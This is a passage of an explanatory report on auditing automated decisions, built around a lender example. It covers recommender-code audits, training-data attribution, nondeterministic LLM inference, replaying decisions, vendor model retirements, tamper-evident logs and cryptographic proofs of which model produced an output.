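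| Ranking | A model forecasts 15 kinds of engagement. A weighted sum gives the score, which two default factors of 0.75 reduce to 56% | The model, the live weights and the live factors |
| Later filters | If switched on, four filters remove posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violent | How Grok chooses the labels |
| Assembly | Posts join about twenty other modules, some at fixed positions | The product behind a video carousel |

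The ranking stage has the most serious gap. The release contains 30 ranking weights, all with a default value of 0.0. If the lender published its equation in that form, z would be 0 and every applicant would have a default probability of 0.5.

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends, where code on the serving path depends on something X has not released. Three are parameter-dependent, six are interface only and four are opaque. One concerns a reputation score for accounts. The formula is public, but the job settings and data snapshots are not, so an outsider can't recompute any account's score.

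The treatment of paying users became harder to trace between releases. If an author had a blue check mark, the 2023 code multiplied their posts' scores by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. In the 2025 code, those boosts are gone or unreachable, and check-mark status is instead an input to the ranking model. An auditor can see that this status may affect a post's score, but not by how much or in which direction.

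The release doesn't define Grok's "spam" and "low quality" labels. Releasing the prompts and the model would only partly help, because running the model again on the same post might produce a different label. X stores one label per post, so an auditor would also need the stored labels.

Code left over from the 2023 system, which X has since replaced, refers to 36 settings that the release no longer defines. The reachability check also showed that the 2025 pipeline doesn't use this code. Without that check, an auditor could have reported the missing settings as a fault in the current system.

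The findings concern published code, which may differ from the code X runs. Some of the 13 dead ends involve features that are off by default, including the Grok labels, and the audit could not determine whether X had turned them on. The audit also did not cover the rewritten recommender that X published in January 2026. The results are most useful as a guide to what to request from X, starting with the live settings, the label definitions and a list of the pipelines in use.

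### Tracing a model back to its training examples

A complete lineage graph would show which examples trained a model, but not which of them mattered for a particular forecast. Developers can easily find this out for the lender's equation by removing one old loan, estimating the three numbers again and comparing the forecasts. They can't do that for every example behind a large language model, because each comparison would require another training run.

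Influence functions estimate the answer without retraining. In the form given by Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, the influence of a training example t on a test case q is

influence(t, q) = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(t)

The loss measures how wrong the model is on a case. g(t) is the gradient of the loss on the training example t, which lists how that loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. g(q) is the same for the test case q, and the ᵀ means that the two sides are multiplied together into a single number. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the final parameters. The formula uses its inverse, H⁻¹, to estimate how the parameters would shift without t. Dividing the product by the number of training examples gives the estimated rise in loss on q if t had been absent, so a positive value means that t helped. Replacing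 g(q) with the gradient of the forecast gives the estimated change in the forecast instead.

#### Example – removing one loan

A simple model forecasts the same default probability for every borrower, the share of 100 past loans that defaulted. Nineteen defaulted, so the forecast is 0.19. With a loss of half the squared error, H is 1 and the gradient for a loan that defaulted is 0.19 − 1 = −0.81. Removing that loan should change the forecast by −0.81 / 100, to 0.1819. Recalculating the average without the loan gives 18/99, or 0.1818.

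#### Why the method struggles with large networks

H has one row and one column per parameter, so for a model with a billion parameters it has 10¹⁸ entries. Nobody can invert a matrix of that size, so practical methods use approximations. These methods also need a gradient for every training example they score.

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Developers rarely train neural networks that far, and Sindlinger and colleagues note that the usual corrections change what the formula estimates. Retraining can also produce a different model by chance, which obscures the effect of one example. If a model learned a fact from fifty documents that all state it, removing any one of them may change nothing.

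### How accurate the current methods are

The most accurate predictions come from MAGIC, a method that computes the influence function exactly by working back through every step of training. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) tested it by removing random sets of 1% of the training data, retraining, and comparing the actual losses with the predicted ones. For Gemma-2B, a language model they had fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller dataset), the rank correlation was 0.97, where 1 is a perfect ordering, while existing methods did no better than chance.

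Achieving this accuracy takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, for each test case. The accuracy declines as the share of data removed increases, and some training procedures need changes before the method works. MAGIC's results apply to a single training run, so the developer must have kept the order of the data and the random starting values. These limits make it realistic for investigating a single serious incident on a model of modest size, but not for routine use.

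Methods that need less computation also follow the training run but approximate each step. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that earlier versions assumed a simpler update procedure than AdamW, the one developers normally use. Modelling AdamW properly raised the correlation between the estimated and true effects of removing training data from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2, and from 0.33 to 0.67 for Llama 3.2-1B, at the smallest training steps tested. With the largest steps, the Llama figure was only 0.28.

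Predicting the effect of removing data is different from finding the document that taught a model a fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a language model invented facts, so they knew which documents were responsible. When each fact appeared in only one document, TRAK, a widely used method, recovered about 90% of the right documents. With fifty documents per fact, it recovered less than 10%, and adding irrelevant documents that resembled the question reduced its success almost to zero.

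They traced much of the failure to averaging. The evidence in a document often lies in a few tokens (words or parts of words), but standard methods average over every token. The usual loss also multiplies each token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token, so a token the model predicts with 99% confidence keeps only a hundredth of its weight. Removing that factor and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens raised recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

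In a separate test on existing data, the model was retrained without the documents that each method ranked highest. Accuracy on the related facts fell by 8% with standard TRAK and by 40% with the modified loss, so the improvement was not limited to invented facts.

Results for ordinary facts are weaker. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models with and without the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, and kept the facts that only the models trained with those sentences had learned. In one collection of texts, at best 35% of the ten top-ranked sentences mentioned both halves, and in Wikipedia at best 26% did. For one method tested on Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one half.

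Those sentences are not necessarily errors. Removing the sentences with both halves lowered the models' accuracy on facts by less than four percentage points, which suggests that the models learned many facts indirectly. The low figures may therefore reflect both how models learn and flaws in the methods.

### Matching text is not the same as finding a cause

Another approach is to search the training data for the model's own words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool built to do this for the openly documented OLMo models. The tool finds the longest passages of a response that occur word for word in the training data, keeps the most distinctive ones, and shows up to ten documents for each. A sorted index lets it search 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds per response.

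The search is very reliable. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, rebuilt the procedure and tested it on 360 texts taken from training documents, and it returned the source document for 357. The other three texts each occurred in more than ten documents, and the search returned some of those instead of the source. But the search needs the complete training data, which most developers don't publish, and indexing one large collection took 60,000 to 70,000 processor hours.

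Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports tests on code in which renaming variables broke longer matches into short fragments that many files shared, so the true source no longer ranked first.

A match establishes that a passage was in the training data, but not that the passage caused the output, and Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against reading a match that way. Suppose the lender's chatbot wrongly tells an applicant that a missed payment stays on file for ten years, and a search finds the same sentence on a web forum. If forty other pages make the same claim in different words, the chatbot might have given the same answer without the forum page. A document can also influence an answer without sharing a distinctive phrase with it.

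The direct way to test whether a document caused a model's answer is to retrain the model without it and see whether the answer changes, ideally several times to allow for chance. Few investigators can afford to retrain a large model, so they rely on estimates, which can differ between methods. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim about the data. The parties to a copyright or liability dispute should therefore agree on a method before anyone sees the results.

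## Re-running a past decision

A reviewer who has the inputs, model version and rule behind a decision can rerun it and check whether the result is the same. Engineers call this replay. For refusal 48213, the reviewer loads model version 3.1 and rule 7, enters a debt-to-income ratio of 0.40 and one missed payment, and gets a score of 0.190, which is above the cutoff of 0.18. The recorded inputs, version and rule are therefore enough to produce the refusal. A different score would mean that something in the record was wrong or missing.

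A matching score alone doesn't prove that the recorded inputs were the real ones, because different inputs can produce the same score. For example, an applicant with no missed payments and a ratio of about 0.633 also scores 0.190.

Replay also keeps the other person's missed payment in the input. To find out what the lender's own rule would have decided without it, the reviewer has to use recomputation, which means correcting the input and running the model again.

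| | Replay | Recomputation |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments entered | 1, as recorded | 0, as corrected |
| Score | 0.190 | 0.142 |
| Result | Refusal | Approval |
| Question it answers | Do these records produce this decision? | What would the decision have been with the right data? |

The reviewer should first re-run the decision with its original inputs, then re-run it with only the disputed input corrected. Both runs should use the model and cutoff from the day of the decision, so that any difference in the result comes from the correction.

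### What a replay needs

Any ordinary computer can replay the lender's equation, because rounding errors are far too small to move a score from 0.190 to below 0.18. If the lender adds a language model to extract each applicant's monthly debt payments from bank statements to calculate the debt-to-income ratio, replaying that extraction is much more demanding.

| Ingredient | For the equation | For the language model |
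|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The ratio and the number of missed payments | The complete text sent to the model, including instructions and retrieved documents |
| Weights | −2.4, 1.5 and 0.35 | A file of billions of numbers |
| Code | The formula | The serving software and its libraries, in the same versions |
| Settings | The cutoff | Temperature, length limit and number format |
| Random seed | None | The starting value of the random number generator, if the model's output involves chance |
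| Hardware | Any computer | The type and number of processors |

The lender should keep the model's weights rather than plan to retrain it. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, points out that even a developer who discloses the code, data and every other component can't ensure that someone else will get identical weights.

A seed reproduces only the random draws. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that a seed can't keep a web page or database row unchanged, or make a vendor process a request under the same hidden conditions. Replaying an agent's decision also requires the recorded results of each tool call.

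The prompt can change without anyone noticing. The template for Llama 3.2, a language model from Meta, inserts the current date into the model's instructions. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong et al., 2026) compared the model's output on different graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most language models. When the tests ran over two calendar days, the change of date caused a divergence of up to 37.6% where there would otherwise have been none, and this looked like a hardware fault. A lender that stores only the template and the bank statement could also mistake a change of date for a hardware fault, so it should store the full prompt as the model received it.

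### Why a language model may not repeat itself

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software uses those scores to choose the next token. The temperature setting controls how random that choice is. Even at a temperature of zero, the same prompt often gives different text on different runs, although the software always takes the token with the highest score.

The cause starts with addition. Each score comes from very long sums, and a computer keeps a limited number of digits, so it rounds after each step. With three significant digits:

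(1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000 + 4 = 1000

1000 + (4 + 4) = 1000 + 8 = 1010

In the first line, 1004 rounds down to 1000 twice, so both 4s are lost. In the second, adding the small numbers first gives a total of 1008, which rounds up. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that many language models use. Adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives about 1.008, but adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1. In a 32-bit format, both orders give the same answer.

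The order of addition depends on how busy the server is. A server handles requests from many users in batches because this is faster. Small programs called kernels do the arithmetic, dividing the sums among a GPU's cores. A kernel may split one sum into parts and then add the subtotals when there are few requests, but give each core a whole sum when there are many. The number of other requests can therefore change the rounding in the applicant's result, although other users' text doesn't enter it.

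A language model can give different outputs when it is re-run on the same input. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that the main cause is variation in batch size, the number of inputs processed together. Many engineers had blamed parallel cores that finish in an unpredictable order. The company repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results each time. But when it computed a row alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, the results for that row differed.

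These differences are tiny and usually don't change which token the model picks. They matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Under another configuration, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it picked "have" instead. Each later token depends on the text before it, so the two answers then diverge.

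Rounding could matter at only one cutoff in the lender's equation, but in a language model it could matter at every token, wherever the top candidates are nearly tied. If rounding changes 1 token in 10,000, a 100-token answer has about a 1% chance of changing, and a 10,000-token chain of reasoning has a 63% chance.

### How much the results vary

Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large Qwen model at temperature zero. It got 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the company replaced the kernels with ones that always add in the same order, all 1,000 completions were identical.

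Hardware adds further variation. Yuan and colleagues ran models under 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. For one reasoning model on a mathematics competition, the standard deviation was up to 9% for accuracy and up to 9,000 tokens for output length, and the gap between the extremes was larger. But the competition has only 30 problems, so three changed answers move the score by 10 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by about 1 percentage point.

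Average accuracy can stay stable while individual answers change. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a model 1,319 mathematics problems at three levels of server load. Accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, but the wording changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. If the model reading bank statements behaved similarly, the lender's monthly accuracy report would look steady even though about 1 applicant in 40 got a figure that depended on server load.

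### Remedies and what they cost

The replacement kernels in the Feynman test are called batch-invariant because a request's result does not depend on the batch. They omit some of the shortcuts that make GPUs fast. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, Thinking Machines Lab processed 1,000 requests in 26 seconds with ordinary kernels, 55 seconds with batch-invariant ones, and 42 seconds with an improved batch-invariant kernel. SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, soon added a deterministic mode based on this work. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reported an average slowdown of about 34% and recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. The mode also accepts a seed for each request, so output can be repeatable at temperatures above zero. Xin and colleagues later found that seeded output still changed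 when another request in the batch used a different sampling method.

A deterministic mode may not cover every model or every way of processing a prompt. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another popular serving program, by comparing the raw scores for each token. With a Llama model, three of four set-ups matched in every comparison. The fourth matched in only 3 of 384 cases when the test compared reading a text all at once with generating it token by token. With a Gemma model, all four set-ups showed mismatches in every type of test. A mismatch changes the text only when the top tokens' scores are nearly tied, but a lender that needs exact replay should test its own model rather than assume that a deterministic mode provides it. The paper's own system, also called Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons and comes with computer-checked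 proofs, but it runs more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode.

Much of the slowdown from these modes may be avoidable. Xin and colleagues observed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that variation arises when the serving program chooses between kernels according to the batch. Their system, Detent, fixes only the values that affect this choice. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes. The guarantee holds only for one model on one installation with one group of settings, and the lender would have to archive all three.

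LLM-42, which Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, describe, leaves the normal kernels in place and checks their work:

1. The server generates a run of tokens, such as 32 or 64, at full speed.
2. It recomputes them in a batch of fixed size, so that the additions always happen in the same order.
3. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, takes the next token from the check and discards the rest.
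4. It continues from there, and sends the user only tokens that have passed.

With LLM-42, customers can ask for repeatable output on individual requests. In a test with 11 simultaneous requests, one of which needed repeatable output, SGLang's deterministic mode slowed all 11 and cut total throughput from 931 tokens a second to 415. With LLM-42, throughput was 911. LLM-42 suits a lender that needs exact replay for a few decisions on a server that also runs a chatbot. When every request needs repeatable output, the checking slows responses considerably, and Xin and colleagues, using their own adaptation of LLM-42, measured a median response time about four to five times Detent's.

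None of these methods guarantees the same result on a different type of GPU. This matters if a dispute arises years later, because the original hardware may be gone. Yuan and colleagues proposed LayerCast, which reduces rounding errors by storing weights in 16 bits but calculating in 32. Smaller errors change fewer tokens, but Cooper and colleagues found that the number of changed tokens falls only in proportion to the error, so extra precision alone never guarantees a match.

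Cooper and colleagues' own method, ReproFuse (September 2026), fixes the order of addition for each size of calculation. It also uses basic instructions that follow a published standard instead of the GPU's specialised matrix circuits, whose rounding is undocumented and differs between generations. The model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic, produced outputs that were identical to the last bit on three types of GPU. Complete runs showed no differences between GPUs in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test. In the twelfth, the attention step, which ReproFuse does not control, changed a single token on one problem but not the final answer. Without any remedy, 31% to 100% of problems had produced different text on at least two of the GPUs. ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

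A lender has to adopt one of these methods before it makes the decision. If the original request ran in an ordinary batch, nobody knows what else was in that batch, and a later run may differ even if the records are complete and accurate. The lender should therefore also store the language model's output, in this case the figure for monthly debt payments, so that a reviewer can replay every later step exactly.

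### Models that vendors change or retire

Many organisations use a language model through a vendor's interface and can't keep its weights. The model name they use may refer to different models over time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" from May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times. OpenAI updated the model behind its "chat-latest" name in October 2026.

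Using a dated version name reduces this problem. All nine vendors that Abraham and Bucknall examined offer dated or versioned names, but only two publish a central list showing which version each general name currently stands for. None of the nine gives outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request is the one the vendor evaluated. A vendor can also change its hidden instructions, safety filters or routing without changing the weights.

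Unannounced changes appear to be fairly common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 access points at 10 providers for more than four months. Shifts in the probabilities of single tokens suggested 37 changes at 7 providers, 34 of them to models with published weights, which customers might expect to stay fixed. The changes were inferred from output, and the two providers whose replies the paper reports declined to give details. A lender that needs to be certain about the weights has to run the model itself.

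A decision cannbe replayed once its model is retired, because requests to a retired model return an error. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude Opus 4.1 as retired on 5 August 2026 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, about 12 and 14 months after the dates in their names. OpenAI plans to shut down the original GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December 2026. All three dates fall well before the end of the two years over which the lender counts defaults. If the lender had used Opus 4.1 for its decision of 3 March 2026, it would have had five months to replay it, while the EU's AI Act will require it to keep logs for six months.

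Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before shutting down a publicly released model, and OpenAI normally gives at least six months for generally available ones. That is enough time to re-run a disputed decision, but only if the dispute has already been raised. OpenAI may also sell some customers dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, so it might be able to re-run an old decision that its customer can't.

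Vendors can remove settings too. The version of Anthropic's interface dated 21 October 2026 rejects any request that sets a temperature, so a customer using it can't set the temperature to zero.

### Why a repeated result can still be wrong

Qin and colleagues define a deterministic system as one that gives identical scores and tokens whenever the configuration, prompt and starting random state are the same. They note that a system can meet this definition and still produce output that differs from what its model is supposed to compute. The lender's equation is repeatable, so it will return 0.190 as long as the other person's missed payment remains in the inputs.

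Making runs exactly repeatable can also hide a model's uncertainty. Suppose the applicant earns €2,000 a month, and the language model assigns almost equal probabilities to a regular €100 transfer being a debt payment or not. If it counts the transfer as debt, the ratio is 0.40, the score is 0.190 and the lender refuses the loan. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.35, the score is 0.179 and the lender approves the loan. On an ordinary server, repeated runs might give both answers and alert a reviewer. With batch-invariant kernels, every run gives the same answer, although the evidence for it is no stronger. The lender could run borderline cases under several configurations and send those with conflicting results to a loan officer.

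## Proving that records are genuine and complete

A replay relies on records that the lender keeps, and the lender is the party under review. If an employee had an improper reason for refusing an applicant with no missed payments, the lender could add a missed payment to the record afterwards, and the replay would then match the refusal.

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) points out that an ordinary log is a file like any other, so someone can rewrite it to describe events that never happened. Organisations therefore restrict access to important logs or send them to a separate machine. That helps against intruders and individual employees, but not against an organisation that controls both machines. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) raises the same problem with Amazon's CloudTrail service. CloudTrail protects the integrity of cloud logs but relies on trust in Amazon, which makes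 it poorly suited to resolving a dispute with Amazon.

### Hashes, chains and trees

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash. Someone who has kept only the hash of a record can therefore check later whether the record has changed.

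A hash chain connects the records in a log. Each new hash covers the current record and the previous hash:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ r_i)

Here r_i is record number i, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins the two values end to end. *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for controlling and logging the actions of AI agents, uses a chain of this form.

#### Example – a chain of three scores

A toy hash function multiplies the previous hash by 10, adds the score in thousandths, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. The chain starts from 0.

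| Record | Original score | Hash | Score after tampering | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.190 | 93 | 0.142 | 45 |
| 2 | 0.142 | 5 | 0.142 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 9 | 0.250 | 59 |

Changing the first score changes the final hash from 9 to 59. This toy example has only 97 possible hashes, so someone could easily alter the scores and still get a final hash of 9. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, which makes finding such a match infeasible.

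Chains are slow to check. To show that one record belongs to a chain of a million, the lender has to supply data for every later record as well. A Merkle tree avoids this:

1. The software hashes every record.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair.
3. It repeats the second step until only one hash, the root, remains.

Suppose a log has four records with hashes a, b, c and d. To prove that the third record is in the tree, the lender supplies d and H(a ‖ b). A reviewer hashes the record to get c, computes H(c ‖ d), hashes H(a ‖ b) together with that result, and compares the final hash with the root.

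Each level has half as many hashes as the one below. A proof for a tree of 1,048,576 records (2²⁰) therefore needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and doubling the log adds one more. Speed is not much of an obstacle either. The software in *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) handled more than 130,000 log entries a second, over a thousand times the average rate of a company that makes 10 million decisions a day.

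### Why an outside party must hold the root

If the lender alone holds the root, it can change a record, recompute every hash that depends on it and present the new root as the original. It can also cut entries off the end. *PerceptFence* (2026) describes a logger whose chain check accepts a shortened or even empty list, because the remaining entries still link correctly.

The lender therefore has to give the root to someone it does not control, such as a regulator or a timestamping service. *Mandato* proposes doing this regularly. If the timestamping service is qualified under the EU's eIDAS regulation, the law presumes that the deposited root is intact. A lender that deposits a root at midnight can alter that day's records until then, so the interval between deposits also matters.

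Two further checks come from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. *Right to History* (2026) explains that these logs can produce a consistency proof, which shows that the log has not forked. In the lender's case, the proof would show that today's tree contains yesterday's tree unchanged, with new entries only at the end. The applicant and the regulator should also compare the roots they hold, because the lender could otherwise keep two trees and show each party a different one.

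### Commitments and procedural regularity

A lender may have good reasons to keep its scoring rule secret, but applicants may want to know that it did not invent a rule to refuse them. A commitment can meet both needs. Before it takes applications, the lender joins the text of model 3.1 and rule 7 to a long random number, hashes the result and publishes the hash. It can't later produce a different rule that matches the hash.

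The random number keeps the rule hidden. Without it, someone who knew the model and the format of the file could try all 1,000 possible three-digit cutoffs and see which one produced the published hash.

Kroll and his co-authors use commitments to support what they call procedural regularity, which has four elements:

- The operator applies the same rule in every case.
- It fixes and reliably records the rule before it knows whose cases will come up.
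- The rule and the inputs are enough to reproduce each decision.
- No interested party controls any random inputs.

In a lottery, such as the one the US State Department uses to allocate some visas, an official could rerun the program until a favoured applicant won. A computer can make millions of attempts in minutes. To prevent this, the operator can commit to a secret number before entries close and combine it with a public number drawn afterwards.

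To show that it followed the committed rule, the lender could open the commitment to an auditor in confidence or use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it. For refusal 48213, the lender would prove that it knows a model and rule that match the published hash and that together produce a refusal for a ratio of 0.40 and one missed payment. The applicant could check this proof without learning the weight of 0.35 or the cutoff of 0.18. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, an abstract for a talk, describes audit logs that combine commitments and zero-knowledge proofs so that the public can check them.

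Procedural regularity is a minimum requirement and doesn't make a rule fair. A lender that consistently refused everyone born in March would satisfy it. A rule can also be written in general terms but target one person, since a postcode, gender and birth month together may single someone out.

### Proving which model produced an output

Proofs about an equation with three numbers take little computation, but they are much harder to produce for a language model, such as the one that might read applicants' bank statements. If a vendor runs that model, the lender can't tell from the answers whether the vendor has substituted a cheaper one. Quality varies between vendors. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests of companies serving the Kimi K2 model, in which some reached only 61–72% similarity to a reference version on coarse measures of tool use.

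#### Zero-knowledge proofs

The vendor first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights. After each answer, it commits to the intermediate results of the calculation and proves that they are consistent with each other. The checker runs random tests instead of repeating the calculation, because they can expose errors with far less computation.

Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's work, provides a simple illustration. Suppose a vendor claims that A × B = C, where

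A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8] and C = [19 22; 43 50],

with a semicolon between rows. The checker picks a random vector, say r = (1, 10), and compares A(Br) with Cr. Both are (239, 543). If the vendor had entered 51 instead of 50, Cr would be (239, 553) and the check would fail. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, this takes about 75 million multiplications instead of 125 billion. Modern systems use a more elaborate relative of this test called sumcheck, which works even if the checker doesn't have the weights. They derive the random values from a hash of the vendor's commitments, so the vendor has to fix its results before it knows the tests.

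Until recently these proofs were too slow to use. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, so a 1,000-token answer would have taken a month. Three systems from 2026 are far faster. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs that cover every generated token for two small models. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) introduces FlashProve, which also hides the weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that does not hide them, so it is meant for models whose weights are already public.

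| System | Model | Speed of proving | Size of one proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 86 tokens a minute | Not stated in the abstract | 1–3.7 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 GPU | 18.78 MB for 1,024 tokens | About 17 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | About 44 tokens a second on one GPU | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens | About 19 seconds |

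The FlashProve figures come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). These speeds can't be compared directly with the older one, because FlashProve and Sable count prompt tokens, which a model can process together. Sable's test sequences, for example, contained only 16 generated tokens. For a closer comparison, Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same Llama model. FlashProve would take about nine seconds at 110 tokens a second.

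Proving an answer still takes much more computing time than running the model. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as its own software takes to generate it, and FlashProve uses roughly 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as a standard serving program. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. If every bank statement fitted within that length, proofs for the 5,200 decisions that the lender made while the credit agency's faulty job was running would have cost about $333. At the same price per decision, a company that makes 10 million decisions a day would pay $640,000 a day.

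The larger obstacle is that both systems' proofs apply to an integer version of the model. Ordinary servers use floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can vary from run to run, but a proof requires one exact answer. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary servers matched the integer model's top choice at every token. An honest vendor therefore can't attach a strict proof to the replies it already produces and has to serve the integer version, which may be slightly less accurate. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text and scored 81.8% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 83.2% for the original.

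A buyer also needs to know how much of a reply the proof covers. By default, a FlashProve proof checks one token. An optional policy checks every token but accepts some departures from the model's first choice, and a reply that the vendor has cut short passes as a shorter reply. Sable covers the whole reply, including the stopping rule and any random choices. Under either system, the buyer should get the commitment from a trusted party, since a dishonest vendor could publish a commitment to the cheaper model.

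Checking only a sample of the calculation reduces the computation needed. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the vendor commits to the model's intermediate results by building a Merkle tree over them, then reveals the few that the checker selects. With Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full proof with zkLLM, an earlier system, took 388 seconds.

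Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, applies sampling to ordinary floating-point servers. Each sampled step has to fall within a rounding tolerance. If a fraction σ of the calculation is bad, k samples catch it with probability

1 − (1 − σ)^k.

A vendor might retry until it gets a lucky sample, so Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts. With σ = 0.5 and 105 samples, the chance that at least one succeeds is at most 2⁶⁴ × 0.5¹⁰⁵, or about one in two trillion. But the guarantee doesn't cover a vendor that skips slightly less than half of the calculation. Lowering σ to 0.1 closes most of that gap, but proving then takes about 6.6 times as much computation. The prototype is still slow, taking 450 seconds of GPU time for one proof with a 0.6-billion-parameter model.

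#### Attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in an isolated area that the machine's owner can't read or alter. The chip hashes the software when it loads and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer installed. A customer compares the signed hash with the hash of the approved software. The model runs as usual, with no separate proof to compute.

The customer has to trust the manufacturer's keys, the chip's firmware and the chip's resistance to side channels, which are leaks through signals such as timing or power use. Someone must also have inspected the approved software, because attestation identifies the program without showing that it is correct. Song adds that the method requires particular GPUs and does not work on some other AI chips, such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a related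 approach that aims to protect both the company's model weights and its users' data.

#### Statistical checking

Someone who has the model can rerun it and measure how much the vendor's answer differs from the expected one. Token-DiFR, a method from Karvonen and colleagues, does this without changing the vendor's normal serving process, provided both sides use the same random seed.

Many servers choose each token by adding random noise to the model's scores and taking the highest total. For token i,

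z_i = ℓ_i + T × g_i

where ℓ_i is the model's score, T is the temperature and g_i is noise generated from the seed. The verifier computes these totals with a trusted copy of the model. The DiFR score is the highest total minus the total for the token the vendor returned, up to a fixed maximum.

Suppose the model is reading a monthly debt payment, T is 1, and the next token could be "100" or "0". The token "100" has a score of 5.0 and noise of 0.2, for a total of 5.2. The token "0" has a score of 4.6 and noise of 0.9, for a total of 5.5. The DiFR score is 0 if the vendor returned "0" and 0.3 if it returned "100". A single difference of this kind could be due to rounding, so the verifier averages the DiFR scores of many tokens and compares the result with a threshold.

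In the tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the vendor was honest. The method reliably detected 4-bit quantization, which saves memory by storing each weight in four bits, within 300 tokens. Its AUC was above 0.999, meaning that output from the quantized model almost always scored worse than honest output.

Smaller deviations are harder to detect. When the honest examples came from two types of GPU, their normal variation nearly hid a change in one model's sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

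The verifier needs the weights, the full prompt, the seed, a trusted copy of the serving software and a set of outputs known to be genuine for choosing the threshold. A customer of a closed model usually has none of these. The vendor must not be free to choose the seed, or it could try many and keep the answer it prefers. At a temperature of zero there is no sampling noise, so anyone can test a vendor of an openly published model without agreeing on a seed.

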